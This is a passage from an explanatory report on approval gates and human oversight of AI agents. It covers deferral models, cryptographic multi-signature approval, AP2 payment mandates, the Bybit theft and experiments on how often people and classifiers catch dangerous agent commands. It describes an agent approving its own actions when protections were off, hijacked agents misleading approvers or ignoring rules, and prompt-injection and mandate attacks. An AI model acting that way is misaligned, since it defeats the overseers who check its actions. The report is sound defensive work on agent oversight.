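Turan credits the main ideas to earlier research on learning to defer, in which a model sorts cases and also learns which ones to pass to a person. The model should pass a case to the person when the person is more likely to get it right. Someone who is right 85% of the time should get a case that the model has a 70% chance of getting right, but not one that it has a 95% chance of getting right.

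Most earlier methods for deciding which cases to send to a person treated that person's accuracy as constant. Zhang and colleagues' method, FALCON, models people as warming up and then tiring. In one of their examples, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and then falls towards 70%. Only cases sent to the person add to their workload, so FALCON can learn to save their attention for the cases where it helps most.

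On four image datasets, FALCON was 0.9 to 3 percentage points more accurate than the next-best method, averaged over different ways of dividing the work. On one dataset, Zhang and colleagues also trained and tested the methods on specific fatigue patterns. FALCON's lead was 0.8 points when people barely tired and 5 points when they tired quickly, which suggests that it benefits from taking fatigue into account. But the people in these tests were simulations that followed the assumed kind of curve.

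*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) treats capacity as a fixed limit instead. Its method, DeCCaF, divides alerts about possible bank-account fraud among nine simulated analysts and a model. It estimates how likely each analyst is to misjudge each alert, then looks for the lowest-cost way to assign the whole batch without exceeding anyone's limit. In the central scenarios, missing a fraud costs about 17 times as much as rejecting an honest customer. DeCCaF reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average and clearly beat the main rival method in five of six scenarios.

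DeCCaF's analysts don't tire, so they give the last alert of the day as much care as the first. Even so, a fixed limit may suit an approval gate better than a fatigue curve, because a company can set the limit without knowing how fast its staff tire. The trading company could send each approver at most 25 requests a day and pass the rest to colleagues.

Mou and colleagues track whether the person's recent decisions were right instead of assuming a curve, so their method can also respond when someone recovers after a break. It outperformed methods that ignore time, again with simulated people. This feedback would be hard to get at an approval gate, since a wrongly approved action may be discovered weeks later or never. The company could plant harmless test requests that look dangerous, but it would need many of them. An approver with a true catch rate of 80% will often catch 14 to 18 out of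 20. Twenty tests can therefore reveal that an approver has stopped reading the requests, but not that their catch rate has fallen from 80% to 70%.

### Actions to bar outright

For some actions, even a careful review leaves too much risk. If an action is worth V to the company, the company should bar it when the expected loss that remains after review, plus the cost of the review, is greater than V:

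p × (1 − d) × L + c > V

Suppose an action saves the company $50 but has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a $1 million loss. If reviewers catch 80% of the harmful cases, the remaining expected loss is $200, so the company should bar the action. If they catch 99%, it is $10, and a review is enough.

This rule relies on averages, which can mislead when a single loss could ruin the company. It treats a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $2,500 the same as a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of losing $2.5 million. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) therefore look at the worst outcomes separately. The two work for the US Federal Reserve System but write in a personal capacity. They argue that detecting and reversing harm can't be enough when the harm is irreversible and intolerable, so companies must make some actions impossible for the agent.

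They start from a formula that banks use for loan losses and adapt it to agents:

expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius

Harm is less severe if the company can detect it in time and reverse it. Banks can also hold capital to cover bad loans, because later income makes up for the money lost, but no reserve can make leaked data secret again. Nagaraj and Lee conclude that the company has to prevent actions that cause irreversible harm.

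In one simulation, a group of customer-service agents sometimes makes irreversible transfers, typically of about $80,000. Reviewers block 90% of the harmful actions they examine, but they can't examine everything. At best, about 6.6 in 10,000 sessions still end with a harmful transfer, or about 660 a year at a million sessions a year. These figures are illustrative and don't come from a real company.

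Attacks in the simulation make harmful actions more likely and recovery less likely, both at once, so the average loss is 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. A company that uses everyday averages for p, d and L could make a similar mistake, because an attacker will choose actions that approvers tend to miss.

Nagaraj and Lee then try to prove that review can never be enough. Their example caps the average loss in the worst 1% of sessions at $2,500. About 0.59% of sessions have irreversible losses of at least $50,000, and these make up 59% of the worst 1%. The average loss in that group is at least 59% of $50,000, or about $29,500, however much the company spends on review and reversal.

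The proof assumes that review can't stop an irreversible action. That is true of an audit after payment, but an approval gate holds the money before it leaves. Even in Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, review blocks some irreversible transfers. If approvers can stop these payments, a catch rate of about 92% would meet the $2,500 limit, provided that each loss was exactly $50,000 and there were no other losses. With the larger losses in the simulation, they would need to catch more than 98%. The case for a bar therefore depends on how good the approvers are, and few companies could rely on tired approvers to catch 98%.

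Nagaraj and Lee recommend either withholding the permission from the agent or moving the action to a separate process with its own authorisation. For example, the trading company's agent could prepare the €40,000 payment and an employee could enter it at the bank. A hijacked agent then couldn't send money by itself. But if the employee copies the account number from the agent's draft, a forged invoice can still succeed. The employee needs to check the number against a record that the agent can't change, such as the supplier's signed contract.

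## Cryptographic approval

If a gate stores approvals as entries in a database, anyone who can change the database can fake an approval, possibly including the agent. In Mozannar and colleagues' tests with the protections off, an agent approved its own actions. A digital signature is much harder to fake, and the system that carries out the action, such as a bank's server, can check it without trusting the gate or the agent.

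### How a signature works

An approver has two linked numbers, a private key kept secret on their phone or a dedicated device and a public key that anyone may know. To approve a payment, the device combines the private key with the text of the payment order to produce a signature. The bank uses the public key to check that the signature matches the text, and the check fails if anyone has changed even one digit of the amount.

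Schnorr signatures are a widely used kind of digital signature. They rely on a fixed public value, G, in a number system where multiplying G by a large number is easy but recovering that number from the result is practically impossible.

1. The approver chooses a private key x and publishes the public key X = x × G.
2. For each order, the device picks a new secret number r and computes R = r × G.
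3. It computes c, a hash of R, X and the text of the order.
4. It computes s = r + c × x. The signature consists of R and s.

The bank recomputes c and checks that s × G = R + c × X. The two sides match because s × G equals r × G plus c × x × G. Without x, nobody can feasibly find an s that passes. The device must never reuse r, because two different orders signed with the same r would let anyone calculate x.

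### Approval by several key holders

A system can require approval from k of n key holders, for example any two of three. The simplest way is a multisignature, in which each holder signs with their own private key and the system counts the valid signatures. With a threshold signature, each holder instead has a share of one private key, and k holders together produce one signature.

*The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (RFC 9591), by Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, specifies a method of this kind. As a small example of a two-of-three version, suppose the private key is 5. A computer draws a line that starts at height 5 and rises by a random amount, say 3, at each step. The three holders get the line's heights at steps 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore its starting height.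 The first two holders' points give 2 × 8 − 11 = 5.

With FROST, the holders never do that sum, so none of them learns the key. Each uses their own share to compute part of the signature:

- the first holder computes r₁ + c × 2 × 8
- the second holder computes r₂ − c × 11

The parts add up to (r₁ + r₂) + c × 5, which is what one person with the private key 5 would compute using the random number r₁ + r₂. The real protocol uses numbers up to about 77 digits long and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key. Each holder also contributes two random numbers instead of one, which blocks a known way of forging signatures.

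IRTF's *FROST* (2023), an earlier draft, explains that threshold schemes assume an attacker controls fewer holders of key shares than the threshold. These schemes are also vulnerable if one computer creates the key and hands out the shares, because anyone who breaks into it at that moment could sign alone.

| | Multisignature | Threshold signature |
|---|---|---|
| What the system receives | k separate signatures | One signature that looks like any other |
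| Who approved | The signatures show it | Hidden unless the holders keep a log |
| Where it works | Systems that can count signatures | Any system that accepts that kind of signature |
| Replacing a holder | Change the list of accepted keys | Issue new shares and destroy the old ones |

A multisignature is the better choice for most approval gates because it records who approved each action. A threshold signature is useful when the receiving system can check only one signature, but the company should then record the signers separately.

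### A wallet with three tiers

Suppose the trading company keeps some money in a digital wallet, a program that releases funds when it receives valid signatures. Its policy has three tiers. The last column is based on the assumption that each key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen each year.

| Payment | Approval required | Key holders | Yearly chance that a thief gets enough keys |
|---|---|---|---|
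| Up to $1,000 | One key | The agent | 1% |
| Up to $50,000 | Two of three | Three employees | 0.03% |
| Above $50,000 | Three of five, then a 24-hour delay | The same three and two directors | 0.001% |

The agent's key doesn't count towards the higher tiers. If it did, an attacker who hijacked the agent would need only one employee's key to send $50,000.

Requiring k of n signatures also lets payments go through when some people are away. If each person is independently unavailable 10% of the time, at least two of three are available 97% of the time, and at least three of five 99%. A rule that two particular people must both sign would delay 19% of payments.

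If the agent proposes an $80,000 payment on Monday morning and the third signature arrives at 2 p.m., the wallet notifies all five holders and waits until 2 p.m. on Tuesday. Any holder can cancel the payment before then. A thief with a single key could therefore block large payments, but blocking them does far less harm than sending them. The delay has to start at the last required signature, because otherwise a payment whose signatures took a day to collect would leave no time for objections.

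The policy needs two more rules. The first is a cumulative limit, because a hijacked agent could otherwise send $1,000 repeatedly. If the wallet applies the tiers to each day's total, a stolen agent key can cost at most $1,000 a day. The second rule puts changes to the policy itself, such as replacing a key holder or raising a limit, in the top tier. These changes move no money, so a wallet that checked only amounts might let the agent make them alone.

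The 0.001% figure depends on the thief having to steal each key separately. If there is a 0.1% chance per year that a single attack captures all five keys, for instance through shared signing software, the risk is about 100 times higher, and adding key holders would not reduce it.

### Tying an approval to one action

A signature protects only the text that the approver signed. If the text leaves something out, the agent or an attacker can fill it in later. For the €40,000 payment, it should include at least these details:

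| Detail | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Action | A yes to preparing the payment also releases it |
| Amount and currency | The agent pays €400,000 |
| Recipient's account | The money goes to a thief |
| Expiry | Somebody uses a forgotten approval next year |
| One-time number | The same payment goes out twice |

European rules for electronic payments work on the same principle, tying a payment code to the amount and the payee.

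A payment can go out twice, even without an attacker, if the network fails after the bank has paid but before the agent receives confirmation. The agent may then automatically retry with the same valid approval. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) proposes two checks to stop such reuse. One compares a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted scope with the hash in the signed approval. The other records each approval's one-time number and rejects any request that repeats it.

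Lan and colleagues at eBay simulated attacks that reused approvals or redirected them to another merchant. A system that checked only signatures and expiry dates stopped none of them, while one with both new checks stopped all of them and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 requests a second. The gap is unsurprising, since the simpler system lacked the checks needed to stop these attacks. Both checks are necessary because repeating a payment to the same merchant passes the first, and redirecting an unused approval passes the second.

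The one-time check can also block legitimate payments. Lan and colleagues' system uses up the number before it forwards the payment, so if the merchant's server then fails, the system rejects a retry. Either the agent has to get a new approval, or the system has to store the outcome of the first attempt.

### Signed mandates for agent purchases

A person who sends an agent to buy scarce concert tickets may be asleep when they go on sale. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, lets the user sign the conditions in advance. A signed statement of what an agent may do is called a mandate. The original version had three mandates, which *Agents of Commerce* describes as covering the rules for the purchase, its fulfilment and the payment. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two:

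- A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy and goes to the merchant.
- A payment mandate covers how the agent may pay and goes to the companies that handle the payment.

Each mandate can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, approving one particular purchase. Users who are present at checkout approve the closed mandates directly. If they will be absent, they sign open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key.

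In an example from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user wants limited-edition gold trainers. The open mandates name the exact model and one shop, cap the price at $200 and expire after an hour. They also contain the agent's public key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without the agent's private key. The shop then signs a checkout for $199. The agent signs closed mandates containing a hash of that checkout, which ties the mandates to that purchase.

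| Who checks | What they can verify |
|---|---|
| Merchant | The mandate is for the checkout it signed, and the items meet the user's conditions |
| Company that supplies the payment details, and sometimes the card network | The amount, payee and payment method are within the user's limits |
| Merchant's payment processor | The payment details were issued for this checkout |
| Anyone settling a dispute who has the mandates and receipts | All the signatures and hashes match |

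AP2 therefore works as a graduated gate. The agent can complete a purchase within the signed conditions, but anything else needs the user's approval. A merchant that isn't sure whether an order meets the conditions can also return an error that brings the user back to approve it.

AP2's designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection, so they treat every agent as a possible attacker. Ordinary code must do all the checking, and a language model may not run the user's consent screen. To stop an agent using the same open mandate for several purchases, AP2 forbids it to present another one until it receives a rejection. This rule fits poorly with the designers' approach because a hijacked agent could ignore it. The company supplying the payment details should therefore count the uses itself, which it must do anyway to enforce AP2's optional budgets, which are cumulative limits on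 repeated purchases.

The user's wishes are also hard to write as conditions that code can check. In the documentation's example, a user wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The merchant and the payment companies can check the price, but AP2's standard conditions have no term for "close to the main stage". The mandate would have to list acceptable tickets, or the industry would have to agree on a new type of condition. Otherwise a dishonest seller could steer the agent to bad seats at $990 with every signature still valid.

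Even a numeric limit can be ambiguous. The AP2 documentation defines the price limit in cents, yet one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50, which looks like dollars. If the consent screen shows the limit in one unit and the payment company applies it in the other, the two amounts will differ by a factor of 100, and the signature will be valid either way.

In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) identified 48 threats to the current version, rated eight as high risk, and demonstrated attacks covering all eight. Some of these attacks manipulate what the agent reads before anyone signs. The researchers built their own test system because they found no complete public deployment, and they scored the threats without added protections. Their results show that these attacks are possible, but not how often they would succeed against a well-defended service.

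AP2 is still developing. In April 2026, Google released the current version and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords. The alliance is basing payment standards on AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent (FIDO Alliance, 2026). Nishant Kaushik, the alliance's chief technology officer, explains that AP2 defines how a user authorises an agent, while Verifiable Intent gives banks and merchants evidence of that authorisation that they can check independently. Card payments may need further changes. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), EMVCo, which maintains the standards for chip cards, is working on a way for the parties to a card payment to see what the consumer authorised.

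### The Bybit theft

A valid signature proves that somebody used a particular key to approve a particular sequence of bytes. It doesn't prove that the key's owner made the signature, or that the owner understood what the bytes would do. The largest cryptocurrency theft known at the time succeeded because key owners didn't understand what they were signing.

On or about 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. Bybit said the attackers exploited its security procedures during a transaction and moved 400,000 units of the currency ether to an unidentified address (Al-Monitor, 2025). Bybit's authorised signers approved the transaction because their screens misrepresented it, so the attackers didn't need to forge any signatures. The FBI's notice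 doesn't explain the deception, but Benjamin's *FBI Confirms North Korean Hackers Behind Record $1.5 Billion Bybit Theft* describes a fake interface that imitated the wallet software.

Requiring more signatures helps little against this kind of attack, because signers who rely on the same screen showing false information will tend to make the same mistake.

No AI agent was involved, but an agent could mislead its approvers in a similar way. If a hijacked agent writes the summary on the approval page, it could describe a routine supplier payment while the tool call contains a thief's account number. The gate should therefore build the page from the tool call and label the agent's explanation as a claim. AP2's ban on language models running the consent screen helps, but the user still relies on the screen to show the transaction accurately.

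### Defences against a false screen

Each signer can use a separate device that reads the transaction and displays it before they sign. An attacker then has to compromise the device as well as the wallet software. This works well for a simple payment, where the device can show the amount and the recipient, but less well for a complex transaction if the device shows only a hash or a string of code. The device also can't detect a forged invoice, so signers still have to check the account number against an independent record.

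Simulation can make complex transactions easier to understand. A program runs the transaction on a copy of the wallet and reports what would change, as some gates do with an agent's commands. A signer who expects to move $1 million would notice if the simulation showed the whole balance leaving. The report must also cover changes in who controls the wallet, because a transaction could hand control to a thief without moving any money at first. The real result may differ from the simulation if conditions change before the transaction runs. An attacker who controls the program can also falsify its report, so signers should run it on a system separate from the one that prepared the transaction.

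A delay gives people time to discover a mistake before it becomes irreversible. This would have been useful at Bybit, where the thieves quickly converted some of the money into other currencies and spread it across thousands of addresses. The FBI could only ask exchanges and other companies to block transactions from those addresses. But a delay only helps if someone examines the pending transaction on a different system and can cancel it. If the key holders spend the 24 hours looking at the same false screen, the payment will still go through.

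Of these defences, only spending limits work even if nobody notices the deception. If a wallet with $1.5 billion could release at most $15 million a day, a thief would get 1% of the money on the first day, and the company might discover the theft before the second day. However, a legitimate transfer of the full balance would take 100 days. A company that sometimes needs to move more in a day could allow exceptions with more signatures and a longer delay.

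The wallet itself has to enforce the limit. If the limit exists only in the software that prepares transactions, an attacker who controls that software can ignore it. Even a limit inside the wallet fails if the signers can remove it immediately, because a false screen could show them a routine payment when they are actually approving the removal. The wallet should therefore enforce a delay before any change raising or removing the limit takes effect.

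## Experiments on people who approve

The 13.6% catch rate in the earlier break-even calculations comes from an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Anthropic was preparing to replace most of Claude Code's approval requests with auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous) decides instead of the user.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

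The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). With so many testers, chance could move the testers' rate by only about 2 percentage points in either direction.

People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In the earlier example of a $2 review and a 1-in-1,000 risk, that drop raises the break-even loss from about $11,800 to $40,000.

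Still, fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure. If the testers had kept up their early catch rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Most of them approved commands without much scrutiny from the start, perhaps out of habit from other work.

Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the experimenters chose when to show it. Unless they chose at random, the testers who saw it after answering 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

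### Adding an inattentive person to a good classifier

Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the person or the classifier could stop a command, the two together would stop 943, or 89.6%. The classifier alone would stop 937, so the person adds 6, or 0.6 percentage points.

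The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. Their overall catch rate was 13.6%, so they would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. The commands that got past the classifier were apparently harder for people too.

On the same figures, having such a person check every action that the classifier allows is worth the cost only when the possible loss exceeds about $350,000. An attentive person who caught half of the 116 would be worth much more, because they would raise the combined rate to 94.5%.

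The person can also make things worse. If the classifier only flags dangerous commands and the person has the final say, the gate stops only the 137 commands (13%) that both would block. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, and people might read more carefully if they got far fewer requests and knew that each one was suspicious.

### How far to trust the 13.6%

Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published the result in the announcement that made auto mode the default. The announcement doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't report how often the testers or the classifier blocked safe commands in the experiment, which makes the 89% hard to interpret.

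Some features of the study probably lowered the human catch rate and others raised it. The testers were not working on their own code, so a mistake would have had no consequences for them. But they knew they were being evaluated, and they saw one dangerous command per session, which is probably far more often than most developers see one at work. The experiment is good evidence that people often approve dangerous commands without noticing, but weaker evidence that a developer guarding their own customer database would miss 86% of them.

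The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour but notes that the classifier still misses 11%. Willison wants more independent confirmation, mainly of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection, and prefers to run agents where they can't reach anything harmful. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems, which only helps if they review them more carefully than the testers did.

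### Approvers who expect danger

People catch a far larger share of dangerous requests when such requests are common. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports on a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands against the clock. The data cover more than 40,000 plays and 409,000 decisions. The game warned players about threats, and about 34% of the commands were threats.

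*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people who don't work in software. Each supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking a ride to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. The volunteers saw one of four versions of the approval request. The simplest version gave only a short description of the action.

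| Experiment | Dangerous or unwanted share of requests | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One request per session | 14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest request | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| Wauters | 34% | 66% |

The experiments used different people and different actions, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from expecting danger. It does suggest that many people can recognise a dangerous request when they are looking for one. A company that frequently plants dangerous requests to test its approvers will therefore probably overestimate how well they do on an ordinary day.

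Watchful players also blocked many safe commands. About 35% of Wauters's players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. In 45% of cases, players blocked a routine command that clears out old build files.

Yan's experiment also tested whether people do better with fewer requests. One group had to decide on all 18 actions. For a second group, a language model allowed 8 harmless actions and sent the other 10, including all 7 unwanted ones, to the participants. A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

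| Group | Average number of requests | Unwanted actions blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Model filters requests | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| User sets standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

Cutting the number of requests saved some time but did not raise the catch rate. The third group did worst, although its members had chosen "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent asked them about an unwanted action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% in the group asked to approve every action. Yan recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment, so this comparison is less reliable.

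An approval in this study doesn't always mean someone failed to read the request. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many people would welcome. Eighteen requests in a few minutes may also be too few to tire anyone, so the result is weak evidence about a developer who would otherwise get hundreds.

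### Habituation to security warnings

Researchers studied approval fatigue long before AI agents, mostly with security warnings on computers and phones. They call one cause habituation, a weaker response to something a person has encountered many times. The brain compares each new warning with its memory of earlier ones and pays less attention if the new one matches.

Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, observed this with a brain scanner and an eye tracker. Fifteen people rated the severity of 40 warnings on five consecutive days, seeing each warning four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same, while the rest changed appearance each time, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom.

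Activity in the brain's visual areas fell as warnings repeated. People's eyes also came to rest on fewer points, an average of 9.1 on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight. Attention fell more slowly for the warnings that changed.

The researchers mixed in new pictures of ordinary software every day. A tired person should respond less to everything, including new pictures, so comparing repeated pictures with new ones let the researchers separate habituation from general tiredness, which Anthropic's experiment can't do.

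Less attention doesn't always lead to worse decisions, since someone might recognise a warning at a glance and still obey it. The same researchers therefore ran a three-week field experiment in which 102 students installed and ranked three apps on their own phones every weekday. Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions the app requested. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must refuse, such as permission to charge purchases to their credit card or delete their photos.

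| Warning design | Students | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same | 55 | 87% | 55% |
| Changing appearance | 47 | 87% | 76% |

Students saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, so a large decline can happen without a heavy workload. They also still knew which permissions were risky. At the end, they rated their concern about the four forbidden ones at 6 out of 7 on average.

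Vance and colleagues acknowledge another explanation for part of the decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the warnings were false alarms. But this was equally true for both groups, so it can't easily explain why the changing warnings worked better. Approval gates have the same problem, because most of the actions that require approval are harmless.

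Earlier experiments produced similar failures much faster. Vance and colleagues cite one by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which people repeatedly dismissed the same message in a short time. When the message's text then changed, only 14% noticed immediately. The task and result resemble those in Anthropic's experiment, in which a dangerous command appeared in a familiar box.

Habituation can also spread between warnings. According to *When information security depends on font size*, people may ignore a new warning because it looks like earlier notifications. If the trading company's gate uses the same window for a customer email and a €40,000 payment, the account manager could get used to clicking through the emails and do the same with the payment.

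### Code that looks right

The testers in Anthropic's experiment only had to recognise a bad command. Reviewing an agent's finished work is harder, because a person can examine it carefully and still miss the fault. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who knew at least basic Python.

Each person completed six short tasks with a coding agent, two of each kind:

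- The agent's code was correct.
- The code had a silent defect, which the automatic checks didn't reveal.
- The code had an obvious defect, which made the checks fail with an explanatory comment.

Participants could read and change the code, run it with their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. The researchers recorded participants' typing, eye movements, heart activity and use of the tools. After each task, they asked participants how confident they were and how thoroughly they had checked.

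In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a gym member's charges, but the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example supplied with the task would not expose the defect. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond running the automatic checks, but often they only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own work. In 35 cases, they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They recognised what it meant in 30 of these and fixed the code in 26. They fixed the other 2 of the 28 without a targeted test.

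Participants' confidence did not indicate whether they had succeeded. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases they got wrong. Asking approvers at a gate whether they are sure would therefore provide very little information. Neither heart activity nor eye movements reliably separated successes from failures.

The time participants spent was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they resolved and 5.8 minutes on those they missed. This somewhat supports IMDA's advice to track how long approvers take, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing the code.

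Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The success rate ranged from 8% for the hardest defect to 75% for the refund error, so the overall rate of 39% would change with a different set of tasks.

A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after an obvious one, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The group with the task in between had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

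### Changing the request

Changing a warning's appearance cut the three-week decline in the phone experiment from 32 percentage points to 11. An approval gate could also vary its appearance, but a red background or a jiggle doesn't show an approver what a command does. In Wauters's game, the command that players missed most often was the harmless-looking "npm run analyze", which ran a script stored in the project that sent data to an outside server. The game displayed the script just above the request, but players approved the command 65% of the time.

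Hossain and colleagues tested whether more informative requests help. The four versions in their experiment gave the approver progressively more to work with:

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55% | 92% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs as well | 43% | 90% | 23 seconds |
| The user's restrictions and a log of earlier steps as well | 33% | 88% | 39 seconds |
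| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24% | 86% | 33 seconds |

In one example, the user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file called report.csv. The fourth version of the request states that the agent built the file from raw invoice rows. Approvers with the third version could work this out only by connecting the steps in the log themselves.

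Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per version, the adjusted difference could be anything from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could mislead approvers, but they didn't test one.

The fullest request takes about 17 seconds longer to review than the simplest, which costs roughly 28 cents at $60 an hour, and it raised the catch rate by 31 percentage points. If that gain held when only one request in 1,000 is dangerous, the fullest request would be worth the extra cost when a missed dangerous request could cause a loss of more than about $900. The gain might well be smaller, because people who rarely see a dangerous request may stop reading the longer text.

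Other remedies have changed what people notice or how long they hesitate, which is easier than changing what they decide. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 chatbot users a two-week trial of a tool that flagged suspect answers. Nearly all said they had become more aware of possible harms, but the researchers found no clear change in behaviour. *The Impact of Multidimensional Warning Messages on Payment Security Behavior* reports laboratory experiments in which warnings made people pause before a payment, most of all when the risk was medium.

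Feedback may be more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues told participants how well their first three solutions had done, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. Every participant got feedback, so practice could explain the improvement equally well.

### Which causes are established

Repetition is the best-established cause of approval fatigue. Vance and colleagues followed the same people over time, used brain scans to distinguish habituation from tiredness, and slowed habituation by changing only the warning's appearance. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits this explanation, but the testers were also getting tired and had watched the agent behave well for longer.

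The evidence on workload comes mostly from what people report. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners linked how closely they monitor an agent to time and fatigue, as well as to trust and how risky a task feels. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents and found 80 in which users had approved actions automatically. It attributes this to the hundreds of requests they would otherwise face. These reports make it plausible that workload matters, but they don't show how much catch rates would rise if people got fewer requests. Yan's experiment, the closest test of this, found no rise.

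Trust is also a plausible but unproven explanation. People may check less after an agent has been right many times, and the drop from 12 of 24 to 1 of 11 after a single correct task fits this explanation. But the smaller group had only six people, which is too few to confirm it.

Hossain and colleagues' experiment and Wauters's game both suggest that hard-to-read commands cause misses. Of the 290 incident reports, 31 involved approval requests that didn't make a command's effect clear. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers struggle to review code written by agents and sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct. A confusing request can cause a miss even when the approver is fresh and paying attention. The idea that confusing requests also wear people out faster than clear ones is still an inference.

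## Tests of automated approvers

An automated approver doesn't tire, but it can misjudge what an action will do or what the user agreed to. Most of the detailed public tests cover approvers for coding agents, mainly auto mode in Anthropic's Claude Code and Auto-review in OpenAI's Codex.

### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes a gate with three tiers:

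| Tier | Actions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and searching files; actions that the user's own rules allow | The action runs |
| 2 | Editing files inside the project folder | The action runs; the user can inspect and reverse it later |
| 3 | Everything else, including commands to the operating system, web requests and edits outside the project | A classifier decides |

Some users had given Claude Code broad standing permissions, such as permission to run any Python program. Since a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere, a permission like that would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Auto mode suspends broad permissions and keeps narrow ones, such as permission to run a tool that tidies code. Anthropic concedes that its list of permissions to suspend will always be incomplete.

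The classifier is a language model that works in two steps:

1. A fast filter answers "block" or "allow" without any reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the filter answers "block", the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning before it answers. The gate stops the action only if this check also says "block".

The reasoning check can release safe actions that the filter stopped, but it can't catch dangerous ones that the filter allowed.

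The classifier has more than twenty rules for what to block, such as deleting stored data in bulk, switching off logs or sending internal data outside. It must also decide whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of the code) doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them.

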